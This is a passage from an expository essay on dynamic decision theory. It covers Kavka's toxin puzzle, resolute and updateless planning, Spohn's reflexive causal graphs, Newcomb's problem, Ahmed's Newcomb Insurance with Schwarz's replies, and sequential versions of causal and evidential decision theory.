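The dinner guest could not keep to his best plan because his judgement was going to get worse. The agent in the toxin puzzle has sound judgement throughout, but she still seems unable to adopt the plan that would pay her most. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire with a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million by 10 a.m. tomorrow if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has this intention, and she can keep the money whether or not she drinks.

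At first she thinks she will form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow. But if that is her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink. She would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, so she considers actually drinking the toxin. But by then the money will either have arrived or not, so drinking cannot bring it to her.

The contract forbids the usual ways of binding oneself. She may not promise someone else that she will drink, or arrange to forfeit her assets or be killed if she doesn't. The contract also rules out hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to herself would help if she took pride in never releasing herself from one, but Kavka stipulates that she doesn't. She also has no statistical reason to think that people who drink are more likely to get the money, because either nobody has had the offer before or past winners drank less often than past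 losers.

Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want to intend, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to believe. On his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The prize gives the agent an excellent reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink.

### What each procedure recommends

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to her and the illness costs her 10.

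| | Prize in her account | No prize |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 90 | −10 |
| Don't drink | 100 | 0 |

A recursive planner first considers the choice she will face tomorrow afternoon. Whether or not she has won the prize, she will be better off by 10 if she doesn't drink, so she predicts that she won't. She cannot intend to do what she is sure she won't do, so the scanner detects no intention and she ends with 0.

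An updateless planner scores whole policies, taking into account how the scanner would respond to each. If her policy is to drink, she gets the prize and the illness, which together are worth 90. If her policy is not to drink, she gets 0. To get 100, she would have to intend to drink and then change her mind, but she cannot adopt that as a policy, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. So she adopts the policy of drinking and carries it out.

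Drinking can be the better policy even if the scanner is imperfect. If the scanner reads her plan correctly with probability r, the policy of drinking is worth 100r − 10 and the policy of not drinking is worth 100(1 − r), so drinking is better whenever r is above 0.55. Wapner (2024) models a version with a lie detector and estimates that present methods are roughly 70% to 80% accurate. At 75%, the policy of drinking is worth 65 and the policy of not drinking is worth 25.

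The two procedures disagree because the prize depends on her plan, just as the hut's opening depended on the hiker's plan. Critics of updateless planning can object that by tomorrow afternoon the agent has checked her account and the money is hers, so drinking would make her ill for nothing. EDT agrees with CDT that she should not drink, because she already knows whether the money is there and her act gives her no further evidence about it. In Schwarz's terms, the plan to drink is choosable but not implementable, and Spohn's consistency constraint excludes it.

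Critics of recursive planning can point out that the recursive planner ends with 0, while someone with the same beliefs and tastes who was going to drink would have ended with 90. This is a sure loss unless, as she will argue, the policy of drinking was never open to her.

Her position is harder to defend than the dinner guest's. At midnight he will think driving home is the best way the evening could end, whereas tomorrow she will still prefer the prize with the illness to neither. A failed resolution would also leave him worse off than ordering a cab, but if she tries to form the intention and fails, she gets no prize, doesn't drink, and ends with 0, the same as under recursive planning. So she might as well try, but she needs a reason to drink that will still count tomorrow.

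### Reasons to keep to a plan

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the most prominent philosophers who think the agent can win the prize.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* discusses a similar problem between two people. A farmer wants help with his harvest, and his neighbour will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help her in return. Once his crops are in, helping her will not benefit him. If he knows that he always does what is best for him from the moment of choice onward, he cannot give the assurance sincerely.

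Gauthier imagines an objector who says that the farmer should make himself irrational by convincing himself, falsely, that he will have sufficient reason to help. Gauthier finds this position consistent but thinks he has a better one. He judges a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well the agent's life goes, including the effects of the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends. A farmer who deliberates in a way that leads him to keep his word can give the assurance and get his crops in. Gauthier concludes that this way of deliberating is rational, and that helping the neighbour is therefore rational too. By the same argument, the agent should drink the toxin.

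It is hard to say exactly which earlier commitments should count. Gauthier first considers ruling out any act that the agent could not have intended while doing what he did before. Someone who foolishly promised to meet a friend for no important reason would then have to keep the promise, even if he needed the time to prepare for a vital interview. If only rational earlier acts count, a buyer who foolishly offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 may take the item and pay nothing. Gauthier rejects both results.

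MacIntosh (2022) lists another of Gauthier's conditions, that an agent should never carry out an intention if she expects to end up worse off than she would have been without it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition if the prize has arrived, since 90 is better than 0. But if the scanner has made a mistake and she has received nothing, drinking would leave her with −10, so under Gauthier's condition she should not drink. An updateless planner might drink even then. If the scanner is 75% reliable and the billionaire pays only for an intention to drink whether or not the prize arrives, that policy had an expected value of 65 in advance.

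The objector can accept that deliberating in Gauthier's way is beneficial and still deny that every resulting act is rational. Levy's *On the Rationalist* (2009) gives a shorter argument with the same gap. In it, the agent can intend tonight to maximize her utility tomorrow afternoon or intend not to, and she should choose whichever intention leads to more total utility. Kavka would agree that intending not to maximize leads to more utility, but he denies that she can form an intention for that reason.

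### Cooperation between successive selves

McClennen's alternative to recursive planning is resolute choice. He pictures the agent as a series of selves, one for each time the agent chooses, who can reach a "cooperative arrangement" under which later selves carry out a plan that an earlier self adopted. In the toxin puzzle, the midnight self and the afternoon self both prefer getting the prize and the illness to getting neither, so both have an interest in the arrangement.

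Game theorists propose recursive planning as the solution for players who do not cooperate. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, asks why one person's selves should cooperate at all, and answers that they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier. That may be so, but the afternoon self already has everything that cooperation could bring her, so she has no reason to do her part, even if she agrees that the arrangement was a good one.

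*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009), an online essay, describes what she lacks as an internal power to create new reasons. It also mentions that a person may be able to make what George Ainslie called a private side bet. She might stake her confidence in her own future resolutions on keeping this one. If she values that confidence at more than 10, drinking is the best choice even tomorrow afternoon, and a recursive planner will drink too. But the side bet has then changed her payoffs, so she is no longer keeping to a plan against her later preferences.

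Jaffray assumes that the selves are at least somewhat willing to cooperate and works out how they could do so. His agents do not maximize expected utility, so they can run into trouble even without a scanner. In his main example, to which we add figures, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds, so she values a bet on black, or a bet on yellow, as though its chance of winning were 1/4. She can commit herself now to a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball drawn is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportions. The bet also pays $1 whether or not she wins, so she values it at $34.33.

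Her other option is to wait for the coin. After heads, she can bet $100 on red, or bet $100 on black and get a sure $2 bonus. After tails, she has the same choice with yellow in place of black. She predicts that she will choose red both times, because she will value the bet on red at $33.33 and the bet with the bonus at $27. She therefore commits herself now. But if she had waited and then chosen black after heads and yellow after tails, she would have ended up $1 richer, whichever ball came out and however the coin landed. Recursive planning leads her to a dominated plan, one for which some other plan is at least as good in every event and better in some.

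### Why working backward is not enough

Backward induction gives the best plan if the agent's choices are dynamically consistent and separable. They are separable if the best choice in each part of the tree does not depend on the rest of the tree. A resolute agent gives up separability. In the urn example, she should bet on black after heads. Now suppose that the alternative to red after tails is also a bet on black, and that the bet she can take at the start pays nothing. The best plan is then to bet on red after either result. Her options after heads are the same as before, but she should now choose red, so she cannot work out which to take from those options alone. Likewise, the toxin agent's choice tomorrow afternoon is between illness and health whether or not there was an offer, but a resolute agent drinks only if there was one.

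She could compare all the complete plans at the start and keep to the best one. But a tree with 30 separate two-way choices has over a billion plans, and Jaffray also questions whether later selves would follow a plan they no longer thought best.

He first considers a minimal form of cooperation called justifiable choice. The selves keep only the moves that belong to some undominated plan, then reason backward through those moves. This protects the agent from paying to return to a position she has already been in, and from paying to avoid information. But she may combine moves from different undominated plans into a plan that is dominated.

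With fuller cooperation, the agent starts by assigning positive probabilities to the possible events in several different ways. For each assignment, she uses ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. Such a plan cannot be dominated, because any plan that dominated it would have a higher expected gain. She then works back through the tree again, choosing by her real preferences, but only among continuations that belong to these plans. She therefore always ends with an undominated plan, without having to compare all the plans in the tree.

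Jaffray doubts that anyone will cooperate without limit, so he also lets each self refuse a continuation that falls short of its best enforceable alternative by more than a fixed amount. In the urn example, the self who bets on black gives up $6.33 by her own valuation, so she will go along with the plan only if her limit is at least that high. The procedure fails if every plan under consideration is refused by at least one self.

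To apply this method to the toxin puzzle, the tree has to show that the scanner's verdict depends on the agent's plan. If the verdict appears as a chance event instead, drinking is worse by 10 whatever the verdict, and even justifiable choice rules it out. When the tree shows the dependence, the plan to drink is worth 90 and the plan not to drink is worth 0, and the plan to drink succeeds if the afternoon self will accept a loss of 10. Jaffray gives no argument that she should accept it, because he takes the selves' willingness to cooperate as given.

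### Spohn's reflexive models

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that the agent can drink for reasons that a causal decision theorist should accept. He starts with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The ordinary graph of the toxin puzzle has two separate parts:

drinking → how she feels

scan → prize

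No arrow connects drinking to the scan, so drinking can only make her ill. Spohn points out that this graph leaves out her intention, the most important thing in the story. He adds a variable for her decision, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that leads her to intend one act or the other. A graph with such a variable is reflexive, because it represents the agent's own decision as one of the causes.

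The decision could go in either of two places. If she does not finally decide until tomorrow afternoon, her decision comes after the scan and influences only what she drinks. In that case Spohn agrees that she should not drink. But the billionaire's offer requires her to decide before midnight. Her decision then has two effects:

decision → drinking → how she feels

decision → scan → prize

If she decides to drink, she gets the prize and the illness, together worth 90, while deciding not to drink gets her 0. She should therefore decide to drink, and tomorrow she should carry out the decision without reconsidering it. This argument uses only ordinary causation, which runs forward in time.

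Spohn then removes the decision from the graph again. Drinking and the scan are still correlated, because they had a common cause, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. The arrow would normally run from the scan to drinking, since the scan comes first. But in Spohn's version of CDT, nothing in the graph may influence the act that the agent is choosing, so he would have to delete that arrow and lose the connection. He therefore draws the arrow from drinking to the scan, against the order of time, and calls it a "shadow arrow". It records the common cause and does not mean that drinking changes the past. With this smaller graph, drinking again has the higher expected utility.

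This resembles EDT, except that Spohn counts a correlation between an act and something it does not cause only if the agent's decision is their common cause. He compares two imaginary cases. In one, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, so someone with the desire may as well smoke. In the other, the desire itself causes cancer, but not through smoking. Spohn says a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

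### Newcomb's problem

Spohn uses the same method to defend a minority view of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

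Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she should take one box. Under CDT, she should take both. As Elga explains in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, she cannot causally affect whether the million is there, and in either case she prefers the extra $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a common complaint against CDT, that its followers tend to leave with less money. The usual answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn accepted this answer for decades but now finds it "self-pitying".

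In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets $1 million and that most of those who take both get $1,000. He still thinks it rational to take both, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Someone who has seen the million in the box is in much the same position as the toxin agent who has checked her bank account.

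An updateless planner chooses a policy using the beliefs she held before the prediction, so she takes one box. A causal decision theorist can agree that taking one box is the best policy to adopt before the prediction, if adopting it would influence the prediction. They disagree about what she should do once she is in front of the boxes.

The answer depends on why the predictor is so successful. In 1982, Ellery Eells drew a reflexive graph in which an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. The agent knows her own beliefs and desires, and once she takes them into account, she learns nothing more from her act about the unknown factor or the prediction. Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision influences the prediction, because the predictor has observed how consistently rational she is. The graph then has the same form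 as the one for an early decision about the toxin, and she should decide to take one box.

Eells's reasoning also shows where Spohn's graph can be challenged. Once the agent knows that she has decided to drink or to take one box, her act gives her no further evidence about the scan or the prediction. Given that decision, she would do better not to carry it out. Spohn has to deny that she can compare her options while holding the decision fixed, and he does so by making each act depend on exactly one decision.

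### Does Spohn assume the power to commit?

For Spohn, being decided includes intending to stick to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. Anyone who can be decided in this sense about drinking the toxin can win the prize. But Kavka asked whether a rational agent can be in that state when she knows she will have no reason to drink. If she can't, her real decision comes tomorrow, and on Spohn's account she should then not drink the toxin.

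Spohn replies that people often make real decisions well in advance. They go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or choose a holiday destination months ahead. A woman may sincerely intend to marry her fiancé even if she firmly rejects him two weeks later. But she cannot form the intention while expecting to decide again, because then she has not yet decided. So the agent in the toxin puzzle doesn't need an unbreakable will, but she must be able to regard the question as settled.

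These examples show that people can decide early, but most people who plan to get up or go on holiday also expect to have good reasons to do so when the time comes, whereas the toxin agent expects to have no good reason to drink. Whether she can still regard the question as closed depends partly on how she is built. The algorithm that McAllister describes only looks up a stored response, so Spohn's graph with the early decision fits it exactly. A person, however, can reopen the question at any time and may know that she can.

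Spohn has also tried to make commitment part of a general theory of choice. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he claimed that reflexive models could unify recursive planning and resolute choice. By 2012 he had sketched a rule for doing this, which works backward through the decision tree but lets the agent decide on several later acts at once. He admitted that he did not know the correct general rule, but noted that he did not need it for the toxin puzzle or Newcomb's problem, since each involves only one decision and one act. According to a University of Konstanz project description, treating when to decide as a further choice for the agent may provide a rationale for committing oneself. In *Reflective choice* (2025), Spohn published a new rule for changing decision situations.

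The assumption of an early decision is harder to defend in Newcomb's problem, because the agent may first hear of the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The comparison helps explain how someone could have an answer ready before she is asked, but if she finds that she was always going to take both boxes, the predictor has already left the opaque box empty, and deciding then to take only that box would cost her $1,000.

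## Newcomb's problem followed by a bet: steps and plans that disagree

Arif Ahmed devised Newcomb Insurance for his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which defends EDT. The agent makes two choices in a row, with the same aims and information. In the earlier cases, something was going to change between the plan and the act. The dinner guest was going to lose his judgement, and the agent in the toxin puzzle was going to have her money before it was time to drink. Newcomb Insurance involves no such change, but a follower of CDT still seems to choose differently when she takes the steps one at a time than when she chooses a whole plan.

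The first choice is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Before she learns what is inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins her $25 if she is right and loses her $75 if she is wrong. Betting that it was inaccurate wins her $75 or loses her $25. She is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her choice.

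| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "accurate" | 100 + 25 = $125 | 0 − 75 = −$75 |
| One-box, bet "inaccurate" | 100 − 25 = $75 | 0 + 75 = $75 |
| Two-box, bet "accurate" | 100 − 75 = $25 | 0 + 25 = $25 |
| Two-box, bet "inaccurate" | 100 + 75 = $175 | 0 − 25 = −$25 |

### Working back from the bet

A recursive planner starts with the bet. If c is her probability that the prediction was accurate, betting "accurate" is worth 25c − 75(1 − c) = 100c − 75, and betting "inaccurate" is worth 75 − 100c. "Accurate" is the better bet when c is above 3/4. She is almost certain of the predictor's accuracy, so she foresees that she will bet "accurate".

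She then considers the boxes. Let p be her probability that the predictor expected her to one-box. Under CDT, the same p applies to both acts. One-boxing is worth 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75 and two-boxing is worth 25 either way, so one-boxing is better when p is above 1/2. But p is high if she expects to one-box and low if she expects to two-box, so whichever act she expects to take looks better. The recursion therefore allows her to take either one box or two, as long as she then bets "accurate".

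The table shows that, whatever the predictor expected, one-boxing and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than two-boxing and betting "inaccurate", and two-boxing and betting "accurate" pays $50 less than one-boxing and betting "inaccurate". So each plan that the recursion allows is dominated by the plan that reverses both of its steps.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* stresses that little changes between the steps. The agent doesn't see inside the opaque box or hear what the predictor expected, and she forgets nothing. If she already knew which boxes she would take, she learns nothing by taking them. Only her belief about which step she has reached (her self-locating belief) changes, and this seems irrelevant to both choices. It is strange, then, that CDT's advice depends on whether we describe the steps as two decisions or as one decision with four options.

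### Ahmed's argument

Ahmed uses the case to attack the usual reason for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. According to Weirich's (2015) review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed thinks this reason relies on a "could-have-done-better" principle. The principle forbids an option if the agent knows that it makes her worse off than some identifiable alternative would have. In the original problem, it rules out one-boxing, which forgoes a guaranteed $1,000.

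Ahmed holds that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences. Followers of CDT break the sequential version in Newcomb Insurance, because they can identify in advance another pair of choices that would leave them $50 better off. He concludes that the original principle is then "completely unmotivated".

His objection is to a causal decision theorist who plans after the prediction. She treats a certain $1,000 as decisive in Newcomb's problem, so she needs to explain why a certain $50 doesn't matter here. He doesn't claim that one-boxing and betting "accurate" is foolish, and EDT recommends it too. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, that plan is worth 0.99 × 125 − 0.01 × 75 = $123 under EDT. The plan that dominates it is worth −$23, because almost everyone who follows it finds the box empty and loses the bet.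 An updateless planner whose prior dates from before the prediction would also choose the $123 plan, for the same reason that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Equilibria of deliberation

To answer Ahmed, Schwarz first works out in more detail what CDT recommends. Deliberating about a predicted choice changes an agent's evidence. The more she leans towards one box, the more confident she becomes that it contains $100. An equilibrium of deliberation is a state of belief about her own choice that gives her no reason to choose otherwise. In this state she may have decided, or she may be stably undecided. This analysis requires a deliberating agent to have probabilities for her own acts, which some philosophers deny is possible.

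If she remains undecided, something other than a rational choice will eventually determine what she does. Suppose first that the predictor can foresee her indecision but not how it will end, so it has to guess.

When she chooses a whole plan, she cannot settle on either one-boxing or two-boxing. If she leans towards one-boxing, she thinks the box probably contains $100, so her best plan is to two-box and bet "inaccurate", which yields $175 if the box does contain $100. If she leans towards two-boxing, she thinks the box is probably empty, so her best plan is to one-box and bet "inaccurate", which yields $75 if the box is empty. When she is evenly undecided, both predictions are equally likely, so the two plans that include betting "inaccurate" are worth $75 each and the other two are worth $25 each. The only equilibrium is to be sure of betting "inaccurate" and evenly undecided about the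 boxes.

If she takes the steps separately, her bet depends on how she reached the first act. If she decided on that act, she trusts the prediction and bets "accurate". If she was undecided, the prediction was a guess with an even chance of being right, so she bets "inaccurate". The first step has three equilibria.

| State at the first step | Bet that follows | Expected payoff | Expected payoff of the alternatives |
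|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box | "Accurate" | $125 | $25 for two-boxing |
| Decided on two boxes | "Accurate" | $25 | −$75 for one-boxing |
| Evenly undecided | "Inaccurate" | $75 | Neither act is worth more |

The undecided state matches the equilibrium for whole plans. If a rational agent had to end up in that state, the two viewpoints would agree. Schwarz notes that some assumptions about how deliberation proceeds might support this, but he favours best-equilibrium CDT, which requires the agent to choose the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. Under this rule, she should one-box and bet "accurate", although she could not settle on this combination if she were choosing a whole plan.

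If the predictor can foresee how indecision will end, the step-by-step and whole-plan answers now agree about the bet and differ only about the boxes. Betting "accurate" is then always wise. When she chooses a whole plan, the only equilibrium is to be evenly undecided between the two plans that include this bet, which is worth (125 + 25) / 2 = $75. Other plans dominate both, but she cannot settle on any of those other plans. The equilibria at the first step have the same values as before, so under best-equilibrium CDT she should still one-box.

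### Adding a coin

So far no plan has been choosable, because Schwarz doesn't count indecision as a choice. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* therefore adds an option at the first step, which is to toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. This adds two plans, whose payoffs are averages over heads and tails.

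| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, bet "accurate" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "inaccurate" | $125 | $25 |

If she settles on tossing the coin and betting "inaccurate", both predictions are equally likely and the plan is worth $75. It is the only choosable plan, because it is the only one for which no alternative is worth more once she has settled on it. But when she takes the steps separately, best-equilibrium CDT still recommends one-boxing and betting "accurate", which is worth $125.

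Schwarz's principle of dynamic consistency is that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. Both directions now fail, because the coin plan is choosable but not implementable, and one-boxing and betting "accurate" is implementable but not choosable. Under a more permissive version of CDT, which accepts any equilibrium, the agent may toss the coin and then bet "inaccurate", so the first failure disappears. But she may also one-box and bet "accurate", so that plan is still implementable without being choosable.

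Unlike Ulysses and the dinner guest, this agent would lose by binding her later selves. She expects $125 if she takes the steps separately and $75 if she chooses a whole plan, so she should pay up to $50 to avoid having to choose one. Extra control seems harmful here because it is evidence that the box is empty. For given contents, the coin plan is never worse than the step-by-step choices. Both are worth $125 if the box contains $100, and if it is empty, the coin plan is worth $25 while the step-by-step choices lose $75. But an agent who can choose a whole plan cannot rationally settle on one-boxing, so the predictor has an even chance of leaving her box empty. Schwarz shows that, with a few technical assumptions, joint control is bad news in this way whenever best-equilibrium CDT makes a choosable plan impossible to implement.

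### Does anyone control the whole plan?

Schwarz grants that CDT can violate the sequential principle but denies that this is a flaw. In his view, the single-choice principle is attractive because an agent should make the most of her present situation. She controls how many boxes she takes at the first step and the bet at the second. The plan that would bring her another $50 requires her to change both, and she can't change both at any one point. If we judge her by the plan she would have chosen, we credit her with control she doesn't have.

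Weirich had given a similar answer in 2010. He held that an agent directly controls the options in front of her but controls a sequence only indirectly, so we should compare each option with its alternatives and judge a sequence by the choices that make it up.

Schwarz compares the agent's successive choices to those of two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does best by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Neither can bring about joint cooperation, so neither is irrational for failing to. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoners have different interests, whereas the agent wants the same total payoff at both steps. Schwarz accepts in *More troublesome sequential choices* that a tragedy of the commons cannot arise between people who care only about the total good.

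The argument from control does not require conflicting interests. Suppose that two partners share their winnings, one choosing the boxes and the other placing the bet, and that the opaque box contains $100. They one-box and bet "accurate", which gets them $125. They would get $175 if both changed their choices, but only $25 if just the first did and $75 if just the second did, so neither can improve the result alone.

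Partners who could talk beforehand would agree to change together, and one person can surely leave herself a message. But a message would not help her if she follows CDT at the second step. Once she has taken both boxes, she takes this as evidence that the predictor expected it, so she bets "accurate" and ends up with $25. For the same reason, Schwarz thinks she has nothing to regret after one-boxing. If she had taken both boxes, she would still have bet "accurate", and so missed the $175 she could have had by betting "inaccurate".

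Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames this use of evidence. Under CDT, an agent deciding whether to perform an act ignores what it indicates about things it doesn't cause, but she uses the same evidence in her later decisions. Ahmed denies that agents have a special perspective on their own acts from which such evidence doesn't count. This objection is stronger than the one from the sequential principle because it doesn't require anyone to control a sequence. A causal decision theorist can still answer that there is no contradiction, because taking both boxes is good evidence that the opaque box is empty even though it doesn't cause the box to be empty. The single-choice principle therefore survives Ahmed's first argument, though this answer won't persuade anyone who already thinks such evidence should guide the first choice.

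The steps and the plan may not disagree after all. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, asks what an agent would believe if she acted against her decision. Suppose she has decided to one-box and is confident that the box contains $100. If she took both boxes instead, she might think that she had surprised the predictor. She would then bet "inaccurate" and get $175, so her decision to one-box was not an equilibrium. Similarly, if she had decided to two-box but took one box, she would bet "inaccurate" and get $75 instead of $25. Only the undecided state would remain an equilibrium, and it matches the whole-plan answer.

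Schwarz raises this question about a related case and thinks the answer is not obvious. The usual recursion assumes that the agent would trust the predictor whatever she did. That is reasonable if she conditionalizes on her act and had thought the predictor equally reliable for either choice. It is less clear that she would still trust the predictor if she had become sure of a decision and then acted against it.

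### Cases with a certain loss

Newcomb Insurance leaves the best-equilibrium agent with $125, so it is hard to use as evidence that CDT makes people poor. The loss is clearer in Psycho Insurance, another case from Ahmed's book. An agent can press a button, which costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 if it didn't. She can then bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses the button and bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the predictor expected, and she could have avoided this by doing nothing. Since she knows that she will bet, she should press the button under CDT if she thinks the predictor more than 50% likely to have expected it.

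Schwarz answers that she should not still think this at the end of deliberation. If she decides not to press the button, she will think the predictor expected that, and with the bet she will gain $0.50. This is the best equilibrium. Permissive CDT appears to allow her to settle on pressing instead, unless the doubt about what she would believe after acting otherwise rules out that equilibrium. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version. That version also helps in Newcomb Insurance, where permissive CDT appears to allow two-boxing followed by a bet on "accurate". This plan guarantees $25, but another plan guarantees $75.

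*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a case in which an agent can pay $0.20 to avoid an offer. If she doesn't pay, she may buy one of two boxes for $1, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in each box it expected her not to buy. If she uses the beliefs she holds before deliberating, she will buy a box she thought she wouldn't buy, and will probably find it empty. She foresees this and pays the $0.20, although she could have kept the money by buying neither box. Schwarz replies that an agent who takes account of her own decision could not rationally settle on buying a box. If the predictor can't foresee how her indecision ends, she makes a profit on average.

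His reply is less successful against a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*. The agent takes box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. The predictor puts nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the box after that one, and a $100 debt in the box before it. Suppose she has taken A. If she decides to keep it, she will think that A is empty and B contains $100, so she would gain $40 by swapping. If she decides to swap, she will think that A contains the debt and B is empty, so she would lose $60 by swapping and $100 by keeping A. Swapping looks $40 better in both cases, so she swaps and loses $60, while a follower of EDT keeps her box and breaks even.

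She has no better equilibrium to choose at the second step. If the predictor can foresee how indecision will end, the first step has no equilibrium. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, is unsure what to say about such problems. He compares the loss to the one in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a debt in the first box of people who will swap and nothing in the first box of people who won't. That explains why she loses money, but she has one aim throughout and can foresee the whole loss. The argument from control shows why she can't avoid it by choosing a plan. Whether a rational agent would want to swap depends on the original dispute between CDT and EDT.

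EDT also has difficulties with sequences of choices. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a dynamic choice problem in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) claims more generally that the assumptions about belief used to show that either theory is dynamically inconsistent also show that every theory satisfying two attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent.

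### Sequential versions of CDT and EDT

How EDT treats a sequence depends on how much of the agent's future conduct counts as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give exact definitions for an artificial agent that is part of the environment it acts in. A hidden state contains facts about the agent that it doesn't know, such as what a predictor expected of it. The agent acts, makes an observation, acts again, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The value of act a after history h is

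V(h, a) = Σₑ Pr(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where e is the next observation, u(e) is its utility, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy. All versions use this recursion, and they differ in how they calculate Pr(e).

| Version | What counts as evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Causal | Past acts and observations |
| Action-evidential | The past and the next act |
| Policy-evidential | The past, the next act and the rest of the policy |

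Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of the next observation is the same whether the agent intervenes on its next act alone or on its whole policy, so there is only one causal version. The probabilities are equal because an intervention provides no evidence about its causes.

This theorem doesn't remove the disagreement in Newcomb Insurance, because it concerns only the next observation. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and pays out all the money after the bet. By then, one-boxing is a past act and counts as evidence of the prediction. Under the recursive definition, one-boxing and betting "accurate" is worth $123, whatever the agent first believed. If the agent intervenes on both acts at once and starts with a 50% probability for each prediction, the same plan is worth $25. Everitt and colleagues' recursion uses the later valuation at the first step, as the dinner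 guest did when he planned with his midnight figure of −5. In Ahmed's and Schwarz's version, the agent assesses the first act by her beliefs at that step.

For EDT, the two evidential versions can give different values. In one example, an agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing in Newcomb's problem. With a 99% accurate predictor and an even chance at the start that the box is full, four of its policies have these values in dollars:

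| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Choosing to look is not evidence about what is in the box, so an action-evidential agent considers the box equally likely to be full or empty before it looks. Once the agent has seen the contents, its second action gives no further evidence about them. A policy-evidential agent treats its intention to two-box after looking as evidence that the box is empty, even before it looks.

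Both agents refuse to look in the box, because both would two-box once they knew what was inside. By their own valuations, the action-evidential agent would pay $489,000 to avoid a free look and the policy-evidential agent would pay $979,000. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility doesn't apply, because here the agent's response to the evidence is a sign of what is in the box.

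Everitt and colleagues also describe a case in which the two versions act differently. Half of all agents carry a parasite that costs them 10 units unless they pay a doctor 4 to remove it. Untreated agents may meet a kitten, which infected agents are more likely to pet. Petting it is worth 1, but both evidential agents would refrain, because petting is a sign of infection. The action-evidential agent values going without the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays for treatment. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. It values going without the doctor at about −3.5, so it does not pay.

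The second figure depends on how the model treats infected agents who meet no kitten. They still perform an idle second act, and the calculation counts only the half of them whose idle act fits the policy. If we leave out the idle act, all the agents who meet no kitten fit the policy. Because they are all infected, the policy is then very slight evidence of infection, going without the doctor is worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent seeks treatment too. The intended reasoning works better if we treat not petting as a disposition that agents have whether or not they meet a kitten. In the model, 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones would refrain from petting, so an agent with this disposition has a 20% chance of infection and values going without the doctor at −2.

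Conditioning on a whole policy still differs from updateless planning. In the example with the boxes, "look, then one-box" ties with not looking and one-boxing for the highest policy-evidential value. Everitt and colleagues exclude it because they also require each act to be best when it is due, and an agent who can see the million would rather take both boxes and get $1,001,000. An updateless planner that scores policies in the same way has no such requirement, so it can accept the free look and take one box whatever it sees.

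## The absent-minded driver: planning without memory

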